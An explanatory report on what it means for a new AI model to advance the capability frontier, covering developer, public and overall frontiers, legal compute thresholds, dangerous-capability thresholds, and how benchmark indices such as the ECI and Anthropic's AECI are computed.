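# Capability ceilings in frontier AI: whether new models advance the frontier or stay below the strongest existing model

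## What does it mean to say that a new AI model advances the frontier?

The capability frontier is the highest level of capability that any model in a stated set has reached. A new model advances the frontier if it exceeds that level. AI developers now often release models weaker than the strongest existing one and acknowledge this in their safety documents. The meaning of this acknowledgement depends on which models the developer is comparing against.

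On 28 May 2026, Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports Anthropic's tests, describes it as the company's most capable general-access model to date. But it also states that Opus 4.8 "does not advance our capability frontier", because an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, remains stronger.

Both statements can be true because they compare Opus 4.8 with different models. Anthropic had decided against releasing Mythos Preview to the public because of its large increase in capabilities, and had given it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Opus 4.8 was therefore the strongest Anthropic model that anyone could use, but the second strongest that Anthropic had. In the company's own tests, it beat its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly every evaluation and remained weaker than Mythos Preview overall.

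### Three frontiers

The developer frontier is the highest capability level among one company's models, released or not. The public frontier is the highest level among models that anyone can use, whichever company made them. The overall frontier is the highest level among all models, including unreleased ones.

A little notation makes the relations between them exact. Let c(m) be the capability of a model m on some agreed scale. The frontier of a set S is then F(S) = max c(m) over all m in S, and a new model n advances it only if c(n) > F(S). Every Anthropic model also belongs to the set of all models, so the overall frontier can never be lower than Anthropic's developer frontier. It follows that a model weaker than its own developer's best cannot advance the overall frontier. The reverse inference fails, since a company's best model so far may still trail a rival's. Between the developer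 frontier and the public frontier there is no such link. A company can release a model that beats everything on the market while it holds back a stronger one, and a new internal record leaves the public frontier unchanged until the public can use the model. (The notation treats capability as a single number, which is a simplification: models have uneven strengths.)

Anthropic's phrase "most capable general-access model" covers only its own products. Whether Opus 4.8 moved the public frontier depends on how it compares with rival models, above all OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had been on the market since April. Two organisations that combine many tests into one score per model reached different answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Opus 4.8 first, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. By that measure, the release moved the public frontier but not Anthropic's developer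 frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI places Opus 4.8 just below GPT-5.5 and somewhat further below GPT-5.5 Pro, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so by its measure the release moved neither frontier. Both organisations nevertheless found Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to be close together.

Companies do not always make clear which frontier they mean. On its product page, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic says the model "pushes the frontier for coding and AI agents" (agents are systems in which a model carries out many steps on its own). The claim is defensible if it refers to models on the market. On the same page, Anthropic offers Opus 4.8 to customers who want to work with "our most powerful model", which is hard to reconcile with the system card unless it means the most powerful model customers can use. A customer who read only the product page could easily miss that Anthropic had a stronger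 model.

The public frontier can also fall. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A week later Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as unavailable, so the strongest model people could use was Opus 4.8. The developer frontier did not fall, because a company still has its model after customers lose access.

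### Models, snapshots and tests

A language model acquires its abilities in training, as computers adjust a very large number of internal values to fit the training data. Developers save versions, called snapshots, along the way, so a name such as "Opus 4.8" may refer to several slightly different versions. Anthropic evaluates more than one snapshot before a release and bases its judgement on the release candidates and on trends during training. It also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Unless noted otherwise in the system card, the published results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place.

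The choice of version can greatly change a result. The CyberGym benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of 1,507 tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In each task, a model receives a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and must reproduce it. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded on the first attempt in 78.8% of tasks, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 1.0%. The underlying model was equally capable in both runs, but the safeguards blocked the work. What a model can do is therefore separate from what its developer lets users do with it, and capability comparisons only make sense between versions in the same condition.

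Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and software that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For example, Anthropic lets users choose how much effort Opus 4.8 puts into a response, with "high" as the default and "extra" and "max" above it. At the higher settings, the model processes more tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) and gives better results. Artificial Analysis ran its tests at "max" to measure peak performance, so its ranking reflects a level of performance that many users will never see.

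ExploitBench, another benchmark in the system card, gives an idea of how much elicitation can matter. Models try to exploit 41 now-patched vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, and can earn up to 16 points for the skills they demonstrate. Anthropic ran the test with and without extra prompts, which are added when a model tries to stop too early or is close to its limit. With the prompts, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 5.02 to 5.45 and Mythos Preview's rose from 9.55 to 9.90, while the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, fell slightly. These differences are far too small to change which model leads here, but similar ones could decide which model counts as the frontier when two are nearly level, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 appear to be.

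A system card covers one model. Anthropic also periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk from all its models together. In a new model's system card, Anthropic explains whether the model changes the latest Risk Report's conclusions. Most statements about whether a model advances Anthropic's frontier appear in that part of the card.

### Who can use a model

General access means anyone can use a model, usually by paying for it. Opus 4.8 went on sale the day it was announced, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the internal values that make it work, so others can download and run the model themselves.

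Under restricted access, a developer gives a model only to outside organisations it has selected. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. Quartz reported that its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco.

During internal deployment, only the developer's staff use the model. Nearly every model passes through this stage. Anthropic's researchers used Opus 4.8 in their daily work before its release, and the company took its examples of the model's failings from a sample of about 5,600 sessions. Outsiders may know nothing about a model at this stage, but it already counts towards both the developer frontier and the overall frontier.

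A developer can offer the same underlying model under two kinds of access at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone may use Fable 5, but its safeguards divert questions on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company repeated the arrangement in September, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Such releases raise the public frontier on most subjects, but on the diverted topics the public still receives the weaker model's answers.

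### Two meanings of "ceiling"

When people ask whether AI has hit a ceiling, "ceiling" can mean the level of the strongest existing model, which a new model may fall below. It can also mean a plateau, a lasting slowdown or halt in the growth of AI capability. This report is mainly about the first meaning, and "capability ceiling" refers to it throughout. Whether there is a plateau is a different question, though people often try to answer it with the same evidence.

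Whether new models beat the strongest existing one does not determine how fast the frontier advances. A company may sell models well below its own best while its best model improves quickly. Progress may also slow even though every new release sets a record, if each record is set by a smaller margin than the last.

Opus 4.8 stayed below the ceiling because of safety and cost concerns that had little to do with technical limits. Anthropic said in its announcement that models as capable as Mythos Preview needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release, and that it expected to offer such models to all customers within weeks. The company was also working on models that would provide many of Opus's capabilities at a lower price. Quartz reported that Anthropic had tried during training to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities relative to those of Mythos Preview, so a weak score for Opus 4.7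 on a cyber test partly reflects that decision.

Public releases can nonetheless lead people to conclude that progress has reached a plateau. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement" on its predecessor, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, welcomed the honesty of presenting a release as a minor step. Willison did not infer that progress was slowing, but someone who saw several such steps in a row and knew only the models on the market might well do so. The same kind of evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, reports the speaker's argument that claims of a slowdown are exaggerated because laboratories are releasing models more often and scores keep rising.

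Either reading is incomplete if it leaves out models that the public cannot use, because the frontier then looks lower than it is. The omission distorts the apparent speed of progress only if the gap between unreleased and public models changes. If the gap stays constant, public models improve at the same pace as unreleased ones, but later.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasters estimate the speed of AI progress from the sequence of models that set new records, so they need to know which models set them. Anthropic includes only frontier models in its own measure of acceleration. Opus 4.8 was not a frontier model, so it did not change the result. An outside forecaster who assumed Opus 4.8 was the best model Anthropic could build would have underestimated the company's progress.

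Whether a model advances the frontier affects how much risk testing it receives. Because Mythos Preview was stronger and had already gone through a fuller assessment, Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological weapons tests on Opus 4.8. It did not have experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge or run trials to measure how much the model helps human participants. If the claim about the frontier were wrong, Anthropic would have skipped tests that might have revealed the error. Risk also depends on who can use a model. Opus 4.8 was open to everyone and Mythos Preview was not, so Anthropic had to consider two additional routes to harm, through the model's use at other AI developers and in major governments.

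The public has a simpler interest in knowing whether the products on sale are the best that exist. News coverage has treated Anthropic's acknowledgment of a stronger model as a concession, as in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. Six weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) noted that the new model "still isn't Mythos". Knowing that a company is withholding a stronger model can also make users suspicious. For weeks before the release of Opus 4.7, users complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some speculated that Anthropic was diverting scarce computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing resources to other projects.

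## How do developers, researchers and laws define the frontier?

The frontier is the highest capability in a set of models, but definitions differ on which models belong to the set and how to measure capability. AI companies usually compare a new model with their own earlier ones. Research organisations rank every model for which they have test results. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York consider the amount of computing used in training. Under their safety policies, companies also assess whether a model could help with specific dangerous tasks. These definitions often classify the same model differently. In February 2025, for instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 described it as both the company's largest language model and "not a frontier model".

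### Comparison with a company's own models

Anthropic's system cards make this comparison most often, though the wording varies between cards. The Opus 4.8 card uses both "our capability frontier" and, in its summary, "the capability frontier beyond our most capable model". Both phrases refer to Anthropic's own models, but quoting only "the capability frontier" from the second would make it seem to refer to the whole industry.

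In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "advances our capability frontier" and called it the most capable model it had ever trained. This is the broadest comparison a company can make among its own models, because it covers every model the company has trained, including any it never released. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, did not advance its capability frontier because the Opus and Mythos lines already included stronger models.

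The July card for Claude Opus 5 uses a narrower comparison set, Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model", Claude Fable 5. This still means that Opus 5 does not advance the developer frontier, because Anthropic's best model overall must be at least as capable as its best public model.

By September, Anthropic had dropped the possessive. It wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 advance "the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". The phrase names particular fields, but it could refer to the frontier of Anthropic's models or of everyone's. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported that it matches or exceeds the 5.1 models on many evaluations. Its AI research abilities were at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, and it did at least as well on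 every reported cyber test. Whether such a model advances the frontier depends on how much weight each field gets.

"Frontier model" is a looser term than "capability frontier". Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as "our most capable frontier model to date", which implies that several of its models were frontier models at once. The meaning of "capability ceiling" also varies. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic uses it for the upper limit of a single model, the highest score that any snapshot of Sonnet 5 reached on a given test. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company compares a new model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed.

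OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4.5 was based on the same kind of comparison. On most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, the model scored below several of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI removed the sentence from a later version of the card. Two months later it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The label therefore mattered more at OpenAI than it has at Anthropic, which published long cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 even though neither advanced its frontier.

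The weakness of a company-relative definition is that every company has a best model, however far behind rival models it is. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores 149.62 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. No earlier Anthropic model in Epoch's table scores above 146.85, so Opus 4.5 advanced Anthropic's frontier among released models. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scores 153.43.

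### Comparison with all measured models

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies signed safety commitments that defined frontier AI relative to the whole industry, as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The commitments did not specify how to measure this, but the single scores from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can be used to do so.

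Leads on such a ranking are short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that first place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. If only the current leader counts as a frontier model, the answer will change several times a year. The Seoul wording is less strict because a model that merely matches the leaders qualifies, but someone then has to decide how close counts as a match.

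That decision matters because the leading scores are often nearly equal. ProPakistani reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models on the ECI, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It would have been Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. But another edition of Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to 161.00, so whether Fable 5 set a record depends on the edition. The uncertainty ranges are about 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Fable 5, so the data don't show which model is stronger.

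The ranking also depends on the tests and the comparison group. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, first of 74 models with 65 points. The score comes from version 5.0.1 of the company's index, which combines nine evaluations of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, so the 65 is not directly comparable with an Opus 4.8 score from an older version. The company also compares a proprietary model only with others in its price range, which for Fable 5.2 is above $1 per million tokens.

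Artificial Analysis draws another frontier, called a Pareto line, through the models that offer the most capability for their cost. A model is on the line if no other model is both cheaper and better. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task to test, more than any of the 72 models it is compared with on cost. A much weaker model can be on the line if it is cheap enough. A company that says such a model "pushes the frontier" may be right about price and performance together, even if the highest level of capability has not changed.

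Rankings can only include models for which someone has results. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased but gives no ECI score for it. A company's strongest model may therefore be missing from the ranking. Conversely, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.8 first even though Anthropic's own comparison put it below the frontier.

### Training compute in law

Legislators have mostly chosen to define the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because the law needs a test that a company can apply before a model is on the market. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Like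 the Seoul definition, this one is relative. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point).

EU law uses compute only as a stand-in for capability. A company may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite crossing the compute threshold, and the European Commission may designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold.

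California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) whose training used "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", with no capability test. The count includes further training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial run. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure.

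Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI gives estimates for some models next to their ECI scores. It rates its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and the others below as likely.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 141.83 |
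| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 147.10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 150.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 148.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 149.73 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the 10²⁶ threshold covers xAI's Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. The EU's threshold covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that scores almost eight points more. But the DeepSeek estimate is only 3% below the threshold, and estimates made from outside the company aren't precise enough to establish which side the model is on.

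A law that defines frontier models as those trained with more than a fixed amount of compute will cover more models over time. A finished model's training compute never falls, so a model that qualifies stays qualified unless the legislature raises the threshold, and each large new model adds to the list. By contrast, a model leaves the top of a ranking as soon as a better one appears. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run grows fourfold each year and that a legislature sets the threshold equal to the largest run of the day. After three years, the largest run is 4³ = 64 times the threshold. A new model trained with one thirtieth of that compute would still legally count as a frontier model, although it might be far less capable than the best model.

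Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than a third of the estimated compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier. A model below a law's compute threshold can therefore be more capable than an older one above it. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because it would exempt more of the strong, efficient models along with some weak ones.

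Compute still has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can plan it in advance and measure it during training, while the results of capability tests arrive late and depend on who runs them and how. It also doesn't depend on which benchmarks are popular. The EU keeps these advantages and allows for correction by treating its compute threshold as a presumption that the developer or the regulator can challenge. California has instead asked its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definition each year.

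Nobody outside the companies that built them can apply the test to many of the strongest current models. Epoch's table has no compute figure for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic says its compliance framework for "applicable" laws covers both California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This suggests that the company expects some of its models to be in scope, but it does not show how much compute any of them used.

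### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Safety policies often set thresholds by whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, rather than by its rank or compute. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, the test for CB-2, which concerns new weapons, has been whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them.

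The notes to CB-2 define the scarce experts as a group of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. The team using the model would have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic measures the model's contribution against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary AI tools improve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also used a fixed baseline. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

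In Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the most serious category was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's freely available model already made the scenario possible, a new Meta model with the same ability would not uniquely enable it. The definition is partly relative because it compares a model's dangerous ability with what is already available. Google DeepMind's equivalent thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. In August 2025, xAI based some of its limits on a model's behaviour, including a requirement that it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A developer can meet such a limit by improving safeguards, without making the underlying model any less capable.

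Ability thresholds can include models that are far from the frontier. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding protections, as it already did with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. This is a precaution, because Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether either model crosses the threshold. Sonnet 5 is below Anthropic's own frontier, but the threshold puts it in the same category as Mythos 5, which is also CB-1 and not CB-2.

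The wording of a threshold can decide a close case. To cross CB-2 before version 3.3, a model had to be able to "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the potential damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19. The newer text sets a higher bar for the model's ability, which must be enough to replace an expert, and a lower bar for the potential damage. Anthropic considers the change a clarification that does not alter its past conclusions. Mythos 5 was the first model to advance Anthropic's frontier with a card published after the change. In that card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That finding comes close to meeting the "significantly help"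 part of the old text, though the old damage requirement might still have kept the model below the threshold.

Developers also have to decide whether a model crosses a yes-or-no threshold when its results improve gradually. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. One group worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage group and 14 of 16 in the rare-earths group said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of novelty were often wrong. Mowshowitz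 agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but he objects that the company has not said what result would have changed its conclusion.

Mowshowitz disputes the verdict on automated research. This threshold is for models that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cited several indicators, including that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. The central estimate is just below a doubling and the upper one is well above it, so the outcome depends heavily on how the company treats uncertainty.

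Thresholds of this kind can also change, but only when someone revises them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report.

The table below applies all four definitions to three models from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out one day after GPT-5.5 Pro. For the company-relative definition, the table compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has an ECI score of 146.64.

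| Definition | Claude Fable 5 (June) | Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the company's earlier models | Yes | No | Yes, on the ECI |
| Beats all measured models | Depends on the edition of the ECI | No; it trails Anthropic's own Opus models on almost all tests | No; 149.73 against 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Exceeds 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Unknown | Unknown | Neither, on Epoch's estimate |
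| Crosses a dangerous-ability threshold | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Unknown |

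## How is a frontier calculated from benchmark scores?

If every model were run on the same tests, the frontier would be the highest score. But developers and researchers run different tests on different models, and they drop a test once most new models score near its maximum. Epoch AI and Anthropic therefore use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. A good mark on a hard paper counts for more than the same mark on an easy one, and the examiners infer how hard each paper was from the marks.

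### From test results to one score per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI, and Epoch built its ECI on their work. They assign each model m a capability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is then

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and 0% as capability falls below it.

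The slope determines how quickly the score changes around 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty much better, but it is useful over a narrower range. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

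Test designers have to trade sensitivity against range when they choose questions. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a designer with 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models, but it has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out the missing scores and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty that discourages extreme values.

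This works because the tests overlap. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are, so the easy and hard tests can be placed on the same scale. A model with few results provides few such links, so Ho and colleagues left out models that had taken three benchmarks or fewer. Less strict cut-offs gave similar capability estimates overall but more outliers.

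The test results don't fix the scale itself. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled the matter by giving one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch instead uses two well-known models as fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

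ECI(m) = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

A single ECI score therefore has no meaning by itself, as Epoch AI acknowledges. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ and argues that its intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so equal differences in score need not be equal gains in ability. This objection matters more for measuring the speed of progress than for deciding which model is ahead, because stretching or squeezing parts of the scale does not change the order of the models.

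### The running maximum

Once every model has a score, the frontier at a given date is the highest score of any model released by then (the running maximum). Ho and colleagues plot their frontier this way, using only models that had the highest estimated capability when they came out. The table applies this rule to five models from their results, each at a high reasoning setting where it has one.

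| Model | Release | Estimated capability | Highest earlier score in the table | New maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | None | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 2.28 | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.51 | 2.51 | Unclear after rounding |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 2.51 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than Anthropic's earlier models, but it did not advance the frontier because o1 was already ahead. Grok 4's score matches o3's to two decimal places, so whether it set a record depends on digits that the published figures leave out.

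Anthropic applies the same rule to its own models. It reports an AECI of 155.5 for Opus 4.8, 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the highest earlier score, so Anthropic plots Opus 4.8 as a separate point off the frontier line. If the set had included only Anthropic's general-access models, Opus 4.8 would have set a new maximum, because the highest earlier score would have been Opus 4.7's.

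Anthropic calculated the score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it used for earlier launches. It also gives the other two models' scores on those 11, so the three scores can be compared with one another, but not strictly with scores from the larger set, because a model can score differently on a different selection of tests.

### Why easy tests cannot rank strong models

An invented example shows what these scores mean in practice and why the choice of tests matters so much at the top. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.3, one with a difficulty of 155 and the other with a difficulty of 140. The formula then predicts these scores:

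| Model | AECI | Expected score at difficulty 155 | Expected score at difficulty 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 43% | 98.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 54% | 99.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 73% | 99.6% |

The three models' scores span 30 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 1 point on the easier one. One more point of capability raises a model's expected score p by about α_b × p × (1 − p). With a slope α_b of 0.3, the gain is 7.5 percentage points for a model that scores 50%, but only 0.3 for one that scores 99%.

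A difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance variation without many questions. If a model's success on each question is independent of its success on the others, the expected gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation) after about 50 questions on the harder test and about 1,900 on the easier one.

Faulty questions make this problem worse. If one question in 200 on the easier test has a wrong answer key, both models lose about half a percentage point for answering it correctly. Mythos Preview's capability, as read off the curve, would then be 1.6 points above Opus 4.8's instead of 2.8. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limit the score that even a perfect model could get.

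Tests that are far too hard have the same defect, because every model scores close to zero. Few models do well on new and very hard benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Epoch AI now gives a model a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch also keeps its results outside that range. Epoch found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so finding suitable tests is a constant problem.

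### How Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The AECI adapts Epoch's method, using the same formula with very different data.

| | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 41 in June 2026, results public | Hundreds, mostly internal to Anthropic |
| Models in the calculation | Models from many developers | About 300, mostly from Epoch's public data |
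| Uncertainty range | 90%, from a Bayesian model | 95%, from 100 repeated calculations |
| Main use | Comparing developers and tracking the industry | Tracking Anthropic's own models |

To build the index, Anthropic combined its internal results with Epoch's, which include scores for other companies' models, and fitted them together to put all the benchmarks on one difficulty scale. Only a small number of models and evaluations connect the internal results to the external ones, a link Anthropic describes as sparse.

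An error in the link could move Anthropic's models up or down relative to other developers' models. It would move all of Anthropic's models in much the same way, so it should affect comparisons between them less. The AECI is therefore better suited to the developer frontier than to the overall frontier. AECI scores also can't be compared directly with Epoch's. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on one index and Fable 5 scored 161 on the other, but the 2.7-point gap doesn't measure a difference in capability. Anthropic gave its version a different name to avoid this confusion.

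The two organisations also express uncertainty differently. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once, and estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch publishes the average of an AI model's plausible capability values as its score, along with a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because they define the scale, and every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

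Anthropic repeats its calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This directly tests how much the score depends on particular benchmarks. But the repeated calculations share most of their data, so their results tend to be similar. For a simple average of independent test results, samples of 80% vary only about half as much as entirely new sets of tests would. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, its range is probably too narrow to show how much a model's score would vary on different tests.

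Outsiders can check the two indices to different degrees. Epoch publishes the code for the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Overview* also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch ranks, funded the original paper. The ECI itself belongs to Epoch alone. As Anthropic says, anyone can reproduce its method with public benchmark scores, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores in its system cards because those depend on tests that only Anthropic has.

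### How much depends on the choice of tests

A single number summarizes a model's capabilities surprisingly well. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues explain an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The shape of the curve seems to matter little, since a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the logistic function. Changing the benchmark that sets the scale also made little difference.

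The choice of benchmarks matters more. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast the frontier rose. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55, but the results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. The overall trend is therefore fairly robust, but its exact speed depends on which benchmarks are included. This test doesn't show whether two closely matched models would keep their order.

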